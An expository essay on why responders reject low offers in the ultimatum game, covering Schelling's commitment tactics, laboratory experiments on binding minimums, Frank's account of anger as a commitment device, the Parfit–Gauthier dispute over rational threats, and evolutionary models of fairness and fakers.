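# Rejecting offers in the ultimatum game as a form of commitment: Schelling and Frank on why anger can pay

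## The ultimatum game and Schelling's argument for binding oneself

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers another, the responder, a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both take their shares, but if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The economist Werner Güth and colleagues published the first experiments with the game in 1982, and economists, psychologists and anthropologists have since used it around the world to study bargaining and fairness.

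Responders in the ultimatum game often reject low offers, although even a low offer is worth more than nothing. One explanation is that being willing to reject offers can benefit the responder. Proposers make better offers to a responder they know to be stubborn, who may come out ahead even if the stubbornness sometimes costs money. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on bargaining and nuclear strategy, explained in the 1950s why a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to back down. Robert Frank, also an economist, argued in the 1980s that emotions such as anger can commit people in this way.

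### The standard solution and what people do

Akdeniz and Van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, use a version of the game small enough to solve by hand. The proposer divides 4 euros and can offer only whole euros. The usual method is backward induction, which means finding the choice that earns the player the most at the last move, then working back to the move before it.

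The responder moves last. A responder who cares only about money accepts any offer from 1 to 4 euros, because rejecting it means getting nothing, and is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of 0. The proposer foresees this, and offers 0 and keeps the whole sum if the responder would accept 0, or offers 1 and keeps 3 if the responder would reject 0. Letting the players randomize adds further solutions, but the responder never gets more than 1 euro in any of them.

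A responder could announce in advance that they will reject any offer below 2 euros. If the proposer believed this, the best reply would be to offer 2, and neither player would then have a reason to change course. But backward induction rules out this outcome. Once the proposer has offered 1 euro, rejecting it costs the responder that euro, whatever they announced, so a responder who cares only about money will accept. The proposer knows this and has no reason to believe the threat, so the threat is not credible.

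The outcome changes if the responder really cannot accept less than 2 and the proposer knows this. The table shows what the proposer earns from each offer, depending on the smallest share the responder will accept (the minimum acceptable offer).

| Offer | Proposer's earnings if the responder accepts anything | If the minimum is 2 | If the minimum is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
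| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A purely selfish proposer who knows that the responder will reject anything below 2 euros offers 2. If the known minimum is 3, the responder gets 3, because the proposer would rather keep 1 euro than none. The responder gains only if the proposer knows about the minimum. A proposer who mistakes the same responder for an ordinary money-maximizer offers 0 or 1, which the responder rejects, getting nothing.

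Real players behave very differently from the standard solution. Schank and Miller (2026), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, draw on several meta-analyses, which pool data from many earlier experiments. Proposers offer 41.5 percent of the sum on average. The most common offer is half, and fewer than 4 percent of offers are a tenth of the sum or less. Responders reject about 16 percent of offers, and their minimum acceptable offers average 27 percent. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen found similar figures in 2004 from 37 papers, with an average offer of 40 percent and 16 percent of offers rejected. They also found that when the sum is larger, proposers offer a somewhat smaller share and responders reject less often. A later meta-analysis, *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game offers* (2019), found that the size of the sum had almost no effect on offers, so small stakes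 are unlikely to explain the generous offers.

Rejections become steadily rarer as offers rise. Schank and Miller sketch the decline as a straight line, from certain rejection when the offer is nothing to no rejections when it is half. On that line, an offer of 20 percent has a 40 percent chance of acceptance, so it earns the proposer 32 percent of the sum on average. An offer of 40 percent earns 48 percent, and an even split earns 50. An even split is therefore about the best a selfish proposer can do against such responders, so proposers may make generous offers out of self-interest.

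A single responder does not necessarily gain by being stubborn. If proposers cannot tell stubborn responders from pliant ones, they make both the same offers, and the stubborn ones reject more of them.

### Schelling's house sale

Schelling published *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) a quarter of a century before the first ultimatum experiments. It is better known as chapter 2 of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The essay is about what he calls pure bargaining, in which two parties would both accept any price within some range rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. Whatever price one party insists on, the other knows that the first would retreat from it if necessary, so the logic of the situation doesn't single out a price.

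Schelling looked for the answer in tactics, above all in deliberately and irreversibly giving up one's own freedom of choice. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection from 1993, he traces the idea to graduate school and says that five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations then gave him more examples.

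Schelling's fullest example is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who would like to pay no more than $16,000. Telling the seller that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, since the seller knows he would go higher. Schelling advises the buyer to make the claim true. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could move the business so that the house really would be worth only $16,000 to him, but he would be no better off than if he had paid the full price. He would do better to make an irrevocable and enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000.

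The bet must be large enough to make paying more than $16,000 worse for the buyer than walking away. At $16,000 he gains $4,000. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, leaving him $2,000 worse off than if he had walked away. He would lose money at any price above $16,000, because his gain on the house would be less than $4,000 and the penalty is $5,000. With a bet of only $1,000, he would still be willing to pay up to $19,000, and the seller could hold out for that.

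Once the seller has seen the bet, he faces a final offer of $16,000 or no sale. He is in the same position as a responder in the ultimatum game, and if he would rather sell at that price than keep the house, backward induction implies that he should accept. Schelling allows one exception, which is that the seller may be enraged and withhold the house "in sheer spite." He gives it only half a sentence, but it is the interesting case for the ultimatum game. A spiteful refusal costs the buyer the $4,000 he was about to gain, and the bet prevents him from raising his price to save the sale. A buyer who had expected the rage would not have made the bet.

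The rules of the ultimatum game commit the proposer in this way automatically, since the offer is final. Moving last puts the responder in a weak position, on Schelling's analysis, though it sounds like an advantage. He borrows a doctrine from accident law, the "last clear chance," which recognizes that one driver may lose the power to prevent a crash before the other does. A bargainer who commits himself leaves the last clear chance with the other side, who must then give way or accept a loss for both. A responder who sets a fixed minimum and makes it known before the offer arrives gives that chance back to the proposer.

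For this to work, the commitment must be irrevocable, and the other side must both see it and understand it. The seller might get around the bet by finding the third party and offering a modest sum for releasing the buyer, while threatening to sell at $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party collects nothing. Making the same bet with many people would help, because the seller would find it hard to bring them all into the negotiation. Schelling also suggests that the buyer might be an agent whose board has authorized $16,000 and will not meet again for months, or that he might declare his limit so loudly that going above it would ruin his reputation as a bargainer. If the seller cannot see or understand the commitment, the buyer only loses flexibility by making it.

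Commitment is also dangerous because both sides may commit. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind a speaker absolutely, so whoever first attaches them to an offer wins. If the parties must bargain by letter, the buyer may sign a binding offer of $16,000 while the seller's binding offer of $19,000 is already in the mail. They then make no sale, although both would have preferred one, and fear of this outcome is a reason not to commit.

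A responder's threat to reject a low offer is the kind Schelling finds most puzzling, one that the threatener does not want to carry out either before the event or after it. The threat is useful because it deters, and if it succeeds nobody has to act on it. Myerson (2009) notes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that if a threat is valuable only for its influence on the other player's choice, there is no general reason to expect the threatener to carry it out once that choice has been made. Earlier game theorists had largely assumed this problem away. Myerson credits Schelling's book with bringing it to the attention of John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, and Selten went on to develop the formal theory behind backward induction.

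Schelling lists ways to make a threat believable, including bluffing, staking a reputation, signing a contract and handing the matter to an agent. A threatener can also pretend to want revenge so badly that he doesn't care what he loses by taking it, but Schelling remarks that this is probably easiest for people who really are vengeful. Near the start of the essay, he similarly says that a sophisticated negotiator may find it difficult to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. For example, someone who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

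Schelling generalizes the point in the book's opening chapter, arguing that being plainly and inescapably rational is not always an advantage in a conflict. He says he has heard that patients in mental hospitals seem to cultivate a disregard for their own injury, which makes them harder to threaten and better at coercing others. These remarks come close to treating emotion as a commitment device, as Frank later did.

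### Testing commitment in the laboratory

Schelling's argument is easy enough to test if the experimenter gives players a way to bind themselves. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, did this with 288 students in Jena, Germany. Each student kept the role of proposer or responder for 16 rounds and met a new partner in every round. Each pair divided 12 euros in whole euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer still received 2 euros and the responder nothing, so a deal earned the pair 10 euros more than no deal.

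A third of the students played the plain ultimatum game, in which the responder entered a minimum acceptable offer that the proposer did not see. Another third played a version in which the responder's minimum was binding and the proposer saw it before making an offer. In the remaining sessions, the proposer and responder committed themselves at the same time, and each saw the other's commitment before the bargaining began.

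If everyone cares only about money, proposers in the plain game should keep everything. When only responders can commit, they should have the whole advantage. A proposer gets 2 euros if bargaining breaks down, so the responder should commit to 10 and leave exactly 2. Chlaß and Miettinen predict the same outcome when both can commit, although many pairs of matching commitments are then equilibria. Their prediction follows because a proposer who waits can always tailor the offer to the responder's commitment, while committing to more than 2 euros gains the proposer nothing and risks making the two commitments incompatible. Proposers should therefore not commit, and responders should again commit to 10.

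No responder committed to 10. The average commitment was about 6.4 euros, which is a slight overstatement because the statistical method counts a stated 6 as anything from 6 to 6.99. The typical commitment was an even split. Commitments were still well above the hidden minimums in the plain game, which were about 4 euros by the last round on the same method. Proposers in the plain game used their power more boldly than these responders did, and with experience about 80 percent of them claimed more than half.

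Over all the rounds, responders earned 1.24 euros more per round with commitment than without it. By the last round the difference had grown to about 2.3 euros where only responders could commit and 2.4 where both could. This gain came mostly from more frequent agreement, not from proposers, whose last-round earnings were not statistically different from those in the plain game. After 16 rounds of learning, agreement was 21 percentage points more likely than in the plain game when only responders could commit, and 26 points more likely when both could. A pair loses 10 euros when it fails to agree, so a 21-point increase in agreement is worth about 2.1 euros per pair, nearly all of the 2.3 euros that responders gained when only they could commit.

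Responders did not end up earning more than proposers, either. When only responders could commit, both sides earned essentially the same over the 16 rounds. (According to the paper's conclusion, responders earned more, but its results section shows no difference.) When both could commit, proposers still earned about 0.35 euros more. These results support Schelling's claim that binding oneself can help a bargainer, but they contradict the further prediction that a bargainer with this power will take everything.

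The stalemate Schelling warned of largely disappeared as players gained practice. Contrary to the prediction, proposers who could commit did so, but over time nearly all commitments on both sides were to demands of 5 or 6 euros, which were compatible.

Chlaß and Miettinen argue that a simple dislike of unequal outcomes does not explain why responders asked for so little, because proposers in the plain game had almost the same power as these responders and used it much more freely. They prefer an account that draws on Schelling's enraged seller. Suppose that a proposer turns spiteful when the responder's commitment rules out an even split, and then counts every euro the responder gets as a loss of θ euros, where θ lies between 0 and 1. If the responder has committed to some amount *c* above 6, a deal is worth 12 − *c* − θ*c* to this proposer and a breakdown is worth 2. The proposer therefore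 prefers a breakdown whenever *c* is greater than 10/(1 + θ). If θ is two-thirds, this limit is 6, so a responder who demands 7 gets nothing, and even a selfish responder does best to demand half.

The model matches the pattern, but Chlaß and Miettinen chose the value of θ after seeing the data, and not every proposer can have been that spiteful. About a fifth of the commitments in the responder-only sessions stayed above half, and proposers seem to have partly learned to give in to them. Another explanation Chlaß and Miettinen favor is that players care about equal opportunity, meaning how many real options each side has, as well as about the money. Answers to a questionnaire on moral reasoning give this explanation some support.

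The effect of a commitment also depends on how firmly it binds. Chlaß and Miettinen describe an experiment by Chen, Wang and Zong (2024) in which responders chose both the minimum offer they would accept and a price they would pay for backing down from it. Proposers conceded more when the price was high enough to make backing down pointless, but many responders set the price too low to do this.

In the Jena sessions, a computer met all of Schelling's conditions by enforcing the responder's minimum, showing it to the proposer, and making its meaning clear. There is good evidence that explicit commitments of this kind raise a responder's earnings, at least up to an even split. Anger or pride might hold a responder to a minimum just as firmly, but no computer displays that minimum to the proposer. Responders in the plain game likewise stuck to minimums of around 4 euros, but proposers had to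 guess them, and pairs kept losing deals until the last round. Proposers may also react differently to a demand made in anger than to one chosen for profit. Every commitment in these sessions was deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show whether proposers would treat an angry responder with less spite or more.

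## Frank's argument that anger and a taste for fairness bind the responder

Schelling's bargainers commit themselves through bets, contracts and boards that will not meet for months. A responder in an ultimatum game usually has no such device and must decide after receiving the low offer. *Credible Threats* (2025) notes that Schelling assumed a threatener could commit and did not derive this ability from anger or frustration. In the 1980s, Frank set out to show that emotions could provide it.

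Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asks which tastes would serve people best when they need to bind themselves to acts they will later find unattractive. In his model, these tastes are very different from the ones economists usually assume. He opens with the example of blushing. A blush may give away a lie, but people known to blush have a great advantage where trust matters. Frank (1988) develops the idea in his book *Passions Within Reason* and applies it to anger, envy, guilt and love.

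### The stolen briefcase

Frank introduces the argument with a hypothetical theft. Jones owns a leather briefcase worth $200, and Smith wants it. If Smith steals it, Jones can press charges. He will get the briefcase back and Smith will spend 60 days in jail, but the day in court will cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. Jones is about to move to a distant city, so he gains nothing by deterring other thieves. Pressing charges would therefore leave him $100 worse off than letting the matter drop. If Smith knows that Jones cares only about his material interests, he can ignore any threat to press charges and steal the briefcase safely.

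Suppose instead that a theft would make Jones so angry that he would give up a day's pay, or even a week's, to see justice done. If Smith knows this, he leaves the briefcase alone, and Jones never has to spend the day in court. People seldom steal from someone they expect to respond irrationally, so a person with this disposition seldom loses pay by acting on it.

A calculating Jones cannot get the same result by resolving to be tough, because Smith can foresee that Jones would drop the matter after the theft. An angry Jones also does what he most wants, but his anger makes punishing Smith worth more than $100 to him, so he can make the threat and mean it.

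Smith's position is like the proposer's, since he moves first and must guess how the other will respond. Frank also gives a bargaining example that is closer to the ultimatum game. Someone known to dislike unfair deals can credibly threaten to walk away even when accepting would leave them better off, which makes them a more effective negotiator. He thinks envy can help a bargainer too, and in the ultimatum game it would do so by raising the responder's minimum acceptable offer.

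Frank compares emotions such as anger to hunger. A dieter can refuse food but still feels hungry, and someone who lets an injury pass still feels resentful. The emotion resembles a tax on certain behavior. If accepting $1 out of $10 brings resentment that the responder would pay $3 to avoid, accepting leaves them $2 worse off than rejecting.

The emotions Frank describes commit the responder less firmly than Schelling's bet does, because they are only incentives. A large enough sum can outweigh the resentment, which fits Oosterbeek and colleagues' finding that responders reject less often when there is more money to divide. But there is no third party the proposer could pay to release the responder from their anger.

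Anger can also be ruinous. Frank opens the book with the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, two families on the border of Kentucky and West Virginia who attacked each other for more than 35 years. Either family could have stopped the violence at any time by not avenging the latest attack. A vengeful disposition benefits its owner when it deters attacks, but when it fails to, the owner suffers the harm of carrying out revenge and perhaps of the retaliation that follows.

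Frank credits several predecessors, including the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who wrote *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* in 1984 and published it in 1987. Promises raise the same difficulty as threats, which Frank illustrates with Schelling's story of a kidnapper who wants to free his victim but fears that she will go to the police. She would promise not to, but once free she would have no reason to keep her word. Schelling suggests that she confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that he could blackmail her. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* objects that few victims have anything as bad as kidnapping to confess. The victim would not need to confess if the kidnapper could see that her conscience would not let her break a promise.

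An emotion can guarantee a threat only if it depends on what the other person does. Anger at low offers gives proposers a reason to offer more, because they can avoid provoking it by offering enough. They would have no such reason if the responder hated all proposers and rejected every offer.

### Spite and the size of the demand

When a responder rejects $1 out of $10, the proposer loses $9. The threat to reject is effective because the proposer wants to keep that $9 and the responder wants to take it away. A merely disappointed responder would accept the dollar, but a spiteful one is willing to lose it to hurt the proposer. That desire to hurt remains after the threat has failed, when rejecting can no longer improve the offer.

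Suppose that an angry responder is spiteful enough to count each dollar the proposer keeps as a loss of *s* dollars. Accepting an offer of *x* dollars out of $10 is then worth *x* − *s*(10 − *x*), while rejecting is worth nothing. The responder therefore rejects any offer below 10*s*/(1 + *s*).

| Value of *s* | Minimum acceptable offer out of $10 |
|---|---|
| 1/9 | $1 |
| 1/4 | $2 |
| 2/3 | $4 |
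| 1 | $5 |
| 9 | $9 |

A responder will refuse $1 if *s* is above one-ninth, because the proposer loses $9 for every dollar the responder gives up. If the offer is $4, the proposer loses only $1.50 per dollar given up, so only a more spiteful responder would refuse.

It is less clear why responders should demand only about half. A selfish proposer would give $9 to a responder known to insist on it. If anger is useful because it wins larger shares, anger that demands more should be even more useful. Frank takes a standard of fairness as given and considers what people gain from being attached to it. His model does not single out an even split.

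The table suggests a partial answer. To insist on more than half, a responder must be willing to give up more than a dollar for each dollar taken from the proposer, and to insist on $9, the responder must be willing to give up $9 for each. A responder who compares the two shares and hates to have the smaller one has an *s* of 1 and demands half. Envy of this kind therefore doesn't lead a responder to demand more than half, although the algebra doesn't explain why people's spite should take this form.

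High demands are also riskier when some proposers don't know about them. Suppose that proposers who know nothing about a responder offer $5, since half is the most common offer in experiments. A responder with a minimum of $5 accepts, but one with a minimum of $9 rejects the offer and gets nothing. The $9 minimum therefore earns more than the $5 minimum only if more than five in nine proposers recognize it and give in. Some who recognize it may refuse out of spite of their own, as in the model that Chlaß and Miettinen fitted to their results. These risks help explain why demands stay near half once people expect an even split, but not how they came to expect one.

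An experiment with angry faces suggests that responders need less anger to back up a demand for half the money. In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, proposers watched a film clip of an angry or a neutral face while reading a responder's written threat, which demanded either half or 70 percent of the money. The angry face raised offers when the demand was 70 percent but made no difference when it was half, which the researchers had treated as a credible demand in itself. This adds to the puzzle, because anger was most useful to responders who asked for more than an equal share.

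### How anger pays its owner

Anger can improve offers in a single meeting only if the proposer can anticipate it. Frank thinks people can partly read one another's dispositions from posture, breathing, voice and facial muscles. He tells of a political rally in Berkeley where a young man on some drug sat on the steps with a blank expression. An Irish setter emerged from the crowd, walked around him and urinated on his back, and the young man didn't move.

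Frank points out that anger would have done the man no good by then, because his shirt was already wet and he was unlikely to meet the dog again. The man's problem was that the dog had seen nothing in his face beforehand to warn it off. According to Frank, the writers he credits with the general idea had not examined whether or how people detect such dispositions, and he regards his attempt to do so as his book's main claim to originality. Experiments are needed to determine how well proposers can detect these dispositions and how easily responders can fake anger.

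Anger can also earn a responder more money by building a reputation for rejecting low offers. People often give too much weight to immediate rewards, and Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, emphasizes that emotions are especially useful to people who do this. Suppose that a responder who rejects $1 today will be offered $4 tomorrow by a proposer who has heard about the rejection, while one who accepts will be offered $1 again. Rejecting earns $4 over the two days and accepting earns $2. But a responder who values tomorrow's dollar at only 25 cents counts the extra $3 as 75 cents and takes the dollar today. If anger makes rejecting feel worth another 50 cents, the responder rejects and ends up with $2 more.

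According to Collins, Frank thinks people didn't simply evolve more patience because evolution builds on what is already there and doesn't find the perfect solution. Impatience may have remained useful in some situations, and emotions may have developed to restrain it where it did harm. Collins is less convinced than Frank that faces reveal much, and suggests that people may avoid cheats mainly because cheats get found out. He also thinks that calculation can sometimes produce the behavior Frank attributes to emotion. A patient responder could reject $1 without anger, as an investment in better offers.

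The briefcase story excludes this kind of investment, since Jones is leaving town and Smith must know Jones's temper in advance. In a laboratory game between strangers who never see each other and will not meet again, an angry responder gains nothing from their facial expression or reputation, so rejecting an offer only loses them money. On Frank's account, they reject it because of a disposition that benefits them in other settings.

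### Is the rejection rational?

If a responder is known for refusing anything below $4 out of $10, a proposer who hasn't heard this, or doesn't believe it, may still offer $1. The responder can then take the dollar or leave with nothing. Philosophers disagree about whether rejecting the offer can be rational.

The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted that it can benefit someone to be this kind of person. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines someone who cannot hide his intentions and who makes himself a "threat-fulfiller," bound to carry out his threats. This person could refuse to cooperate unless he got the largest share of the benefits, and people who always acted in their own interests would give it to him. But in Parfit's view, the benefits of the disposition do not make it rational to carry out a threat that has failed, so the responder would be irrational to reject the dollar even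 though it may have been rational to become stubborn.

Parfit (2001) supports this in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* with a case adapted from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. He then beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. If the robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, these acts give no further protection. Parfit concludes that taking the drug was rational but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Similarly, a responder's temper can influence the offer only before the proposer makes it.

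*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* makes the same point in terms of envy. A rational person might envy the rewards that come to people with a certain disposition without envying the choices it leads them to make. For example, someone could wish for the offers a stubborn responder usually gets and still accept $1 if offered it.

David Gauthier, the philosopher Parfit was answering, thought this separates the disposition from the act too sharply. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) gives the example of two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each would do better if they harvested together. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so once he has received help, he would gain nothing by returning it. His neighbor knows this and will not help without a sincere assurance. The first farmer cannot sincerely promise to do what he knows he will have good reason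 not to do, so each harvests alone.

Gauthier blames the idea that a person should judge each act only by its consequences from that moment on. He proposes that the farmer choose between whole courses of action. His best course is to give a sincere assurance that he will return help, receive help and then return it, and this gives him a sufficient reason to return it when the time comes. By the same reasoning, it would be rational for the responder to reject the dollar if being ready to reject low offers was part of the responder's best course.

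But the farmer has to keep his assurance only after it has brought him the help he wanted, whereas the responder has to carry out a threat only after it has failed to bring a better offer. In his work on nuclear deterrence in the 1980s, Gauthier defended carrying out some failed threats, but in his 1994 theory he defends only the keeping of assurances.

Gauthier at first held that it is rational to act on any disposition one had good reason to acquire. Parfit challenged this view with a story about two people on a desert island. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to enslave the other, who protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier accepted that his view makes it rational to refuse to hand over the coconut and die. On that view, the responder should reject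 the offer of a dollar.

Gauthier later allowed people to abandon a disposition once they know it has made their lives worse. On this view, whether the responder should reject a $1 offer depends on earlier games. If ten earlier proposers offered $4 when they would otherwise have offered $1, the responder has gained $30 by being stubborn, and it is still rational to give up $1 by rejecting the offer. If this is the responder's only game, being stubborn has gained nothing, and the responder should take the dollar. Parfit finds it strange that past gains should matter. He asks why he should keep ignoring threats when doing so will kill him, merely because it once saved his life.

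Parfit suggests that Gauthier could consider only whether a disposition is beneficial at the time of acting. The responder would then have reason to reject only if remaining stubborn would bring better offers later. But this would weaken Gauthier's case for keeping promises, because a farmer on his way to Florida no longer benefits from being trustworthy.

A responder might say that they were too angry to accept. Parfit replies that a person could have done something, in the sense that matters, if only their own desires or dispositions prevented it. Anger may shield the responder from some kinds of criticism, but it does not make the rejection rational.

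Gauthier also argued that people would do better if they believed his theory, so even the ordinary theory of self-interest recommends believing it. Parfit reports the philosopher Shelly Kagan's reply that if the ordinary theory is true, Gauthier's conflicting theory must be false, and if the ordinary theory is false, its recommendation gives no reason to believe Gauthier's. Kagan's reply seems decisive against this argument, and Parfit's position is more convincing for a threat that has failed in a one-off game.

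Frank avoids much of the dispute by treating it as a matter of definition. He uses "rational" to mean self-interested, so he counts rejecting the dollar as irrational. He notes that other writers call an act rational if it is an effective means to whatever the person wants, and that by this standard even a bloody family feud can be rational. An angry responder who wants to punish the proposer more than they want $1 would be rational in that sense. Frank says nothing important depends on which definition is chosen.

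*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that Frank's theory, especially after his later revisions, commits him to a version of Gauthier's "constrained maximization," and it regards the criticism of that idea as devastating. But Frank doesn't seem to need Gauthier's idea to explain the ultimatum game. If anger really changes the responder's preferences, a proposer who knows this can use ordinary backward induction to work out that the responder will reject $1 and accept $4. This explanation requires only that the anger exists and that the proposer knows about it, whether or not the rejection counts as rational.

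Frank suggests that an apparently wasteful act might serve a person's interests by shaping their character. He argues that someone who skips the tip at a distant restaurant they will never visit again weakens the feelings that keep them honest elsewhere, and that other people may notice the change. A responder who accepts an insulting offer might likewise become easier to exploit. In that case, rejecting $1 could be worth the loss even by Parfit's standard, though Frank makes the argument about honesty and not about anger. He is also unsure how much a person gains this way, and says he doesn't know whether his own honesty in paying taxes brings him more than he could safely steal from the government.

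The dispute matters more to a responder who is not naturally angry and wants to become stubborn by choice. Gauthier held that people could not form an intention to retaliate if they believed that retaliating would be irrational. Parfit thought they sometimes could, though they might need drugs or hypnosis. An angry responder does not have this difficulty, because they can want to hurt the proposer without first believing that doing so is rational.

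## Whether proposers can tell who will reject

A responder who is committed to rejecting low offers loses money and gains nothing if proposers can't tell. Frank's argument therefore depends on how well proposers can judge a person's temper from their face and reputation. How accurate those judgments must be depends on how many other responders are equally stubborn.

### How much recognition is enough

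In an invented example, a proposer divides $10 and can offer either $2 or $4. Committed responders reject $2 and accept $4, while pliant responders accept both. Proposers care only about money. In a fraction *p* of encounters the proposer learns the responder's type, and in the rest knows only how common each type is.

A proposer who recognizes a committed responder offers $4 and keeps $6, because an offer of $2 would earn nothing. One who recognizes a pliant responder offers $2 and keeps $8. A proposer who can't tell which kind of responder he faces can offer $4 and be certain of $6, or offer $2 and earn $8 from a pliant responder but nothing from a committed one. If a share *c* of responders is committed, the $2 offer earns 8(1 − *c*) dollars on average, which is more than $6 when *c* is below one quarter.

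When fewer than a quarter of responders are committed, proposers offer $2 to everyone they cannot read. A committed responder gets $4 from proposers who recognize the commitment and nothing from the others, for an average of 4*p* dollars, where *p* is the chance that a proposer recognizes a responder's type. A pliant responder always gets $2, so committed responders earn more only if *p* is above one half. When more than a quarter are committed, proposers offer $4 to everyone they cannot read. Committed responders then always get $4, while pliant ones get $2 from proposers who recognize them and $4 from the others, for an average of 4 − 2*p* dollars. Committed responders therefore earn more at any *p* above zero.

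| *p* | Committed, when under a quarter are | Pliant, when under a quarter are committed | Committed, when over a quarter are | Pliant, when over a quarter are committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $2 | $4 | $4 |
| 0.1 | $0.40 | $2 | $4 | $3.80 |
| 0.5 | $2 | $2 | $4 | $3 |
| 1 | $4 | $2 | $4 | $2 |

Suppose the type that earns more becomes more common over time, through inheritance or imitation. With *p* at 0.1, committed responders would die out if they were rare at first but persist if they were already common. Poor recognition can therefore sustain commitment that is already common, but it can't explain how commitment began.

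Formal models of evolution give similar results. In 1992, Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed the indirect evolutionary approach, in which people choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, but the preferences that bring the most material success spread. In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, Huck and Oechssler (1998) explain that a taste for revenge can spread in this model because players recognize one another's preferences, so proposers make fair offers to vengeful responders. Such recognition corresponds to a *p* of 1. Akdeniz and Van Veelen add that with recognition this good, responders with ever higher demands will do best.

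Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, assumed that proposers know much less about responders. In the simpler of their two models, everyone plays both roles and offers are either high or low, with the high offer below half. A "reasonable" player offers the low share and accepts anything, while a "fair" player offers the high share and rejects anything less. A third type offers the high share but would accept the low one. If proposers know nothing about responders, the reasonable strategy always wins in the end. As long as everyone makes high offers, players who would accept a low offer earn as much as those who would reject it, so the more accepting players can become more common by chance until low offers are profitable.

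Nowak and colleagues then suppose that proposers have some information about what responders will accept, so players who usually make the high offer give slightly less, on average, to responders who would accept less. Any reduction, however small, stops the drift, because insisting on the high share now earns more than being willing to accept less. The population ends up either all reasonable or all fair, depending on where it starts. For example, if the high offer is 40 percent of the sum and the average reduction is 10 percentage points, fair players will displace reasonable ones whenever they make up more than 30 percent of a population containing only those two types. With full information, the fair strategy eventually takes over.

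Their second model is a computer simulation with 100 players and a full range of offers. Some fraction of the players hears about each accepted deal. Proposers offer the smaller of their usual amount and the lowest amount they know the responder has accepted, and occasionally try something lower. Offers and the minimums responders will accept fall almost to nothing when no one hears about past deals, but approach half of the total as more players hear about them.

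However, the even split arises partly because Nowak and colleagues exclude players who demand more as responders than they would keep as proposers. They note that without this restriction, perfect knowledge would push offers up to nearly the whole sum. Their model therefore explains how a reputation can support high minimums better than it explains why those minimums stop at half.

### Fakers and green beards

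Huck and Oechssler doubt that proposers can usually recognize a vengeful responder, because every responder has an incentive to imitate one. In the invented example, a faker looks exactly like a committed responder but accepts $2. As long as proposers offer $2 to people they cannot read, the faker gets $4 with probability *p* and $2 otherwise, an average of 2 + 2*p*. This is more than both the committed responder's 4*p* and the pliant responder's 2, unless *p* is 0 or 1.

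When committed responders are common enough for proposers to offer $4 to responders whose type they can't tell, fakers and committed responders both get $4. Fakers then earn more than committed responders only if some proposers make low offers, by mistake or as a test. But if fakers make up more than three-quarters of the people who look committed, a proposer earns more on average by offering all of them $2, so looking committed no longer brings a higher offer.

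Biologists call a version of this difficulty the greenbeard problem. In 1976 Richard Dawkins imagined a gene that gives its carriers green beards and makes them help anyone else who has one. The gene could spread because its carriers help each other, but a carrier who kept the beard and stopped helping would do even better. Some philosophers argue that Frank's theory and later accounts of morality as a commitment device rely on a greenbeard, a visible marker that has to stay linked to a behavior. The link is secure only if a single gene produces the marker, the behavior and the ability to recognize the marker in others. Biologists have found genes like this in amoebas and other microbes, but a human temper and its outward signs involve far too many genes to be linked this way.

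Frank replied that an honest signal might be too complicated for fakers to copy. The critics answer that a faker would not have to build the signal from scratch, because a descendant of genuinely angry people could inherit the angry face and lose only the willingness to act on it. Frank also suggested that honest signalers could keep changing their signal to stay ahead of fakers. But for greenbeards, a new signal is useless until at least two unrelated individuals have it and respond to it, whereas the first faker benefits immediately.

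Greenbeards gain only when they meet each other, but a stubborn responder in the ultimatum game can gain from any selfish proposer who notices the stubbornness. Proposers have a reason to notice, since in the example recognizing a committed responder earns them $6 instead of nothing. Fakers, however, remain as serious a threat as before.

Akdeniz and Van Veelen accept that fakers would undermine the signal as they became more common, but they don't think this rules out commitment. They think proposers don't have to recognize committed responders reliably, as long as being committed sometimes brings a better offer. They argue that once faking is possible, a population is unstable if everyone is committed or if nobody is. They expect an endless tug of war between proposers, the truly committed and the fakers.

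The example supports only part of this reply. If more than a quarter of responders are already committed, an occasional better offer is enough. If committed responders are rare, proposers must recognize them more than half the time, so a population without commitment can be stable when proposers learn little from faces and reputations. Akdeniz and Van Veelen largely set aside how commitment became believable. Instead, they take the fact that people reject offers as evidence that it did evolve to be believable, but the strength of this evidence depends on how well other explanations for the rejections can be ruled out.

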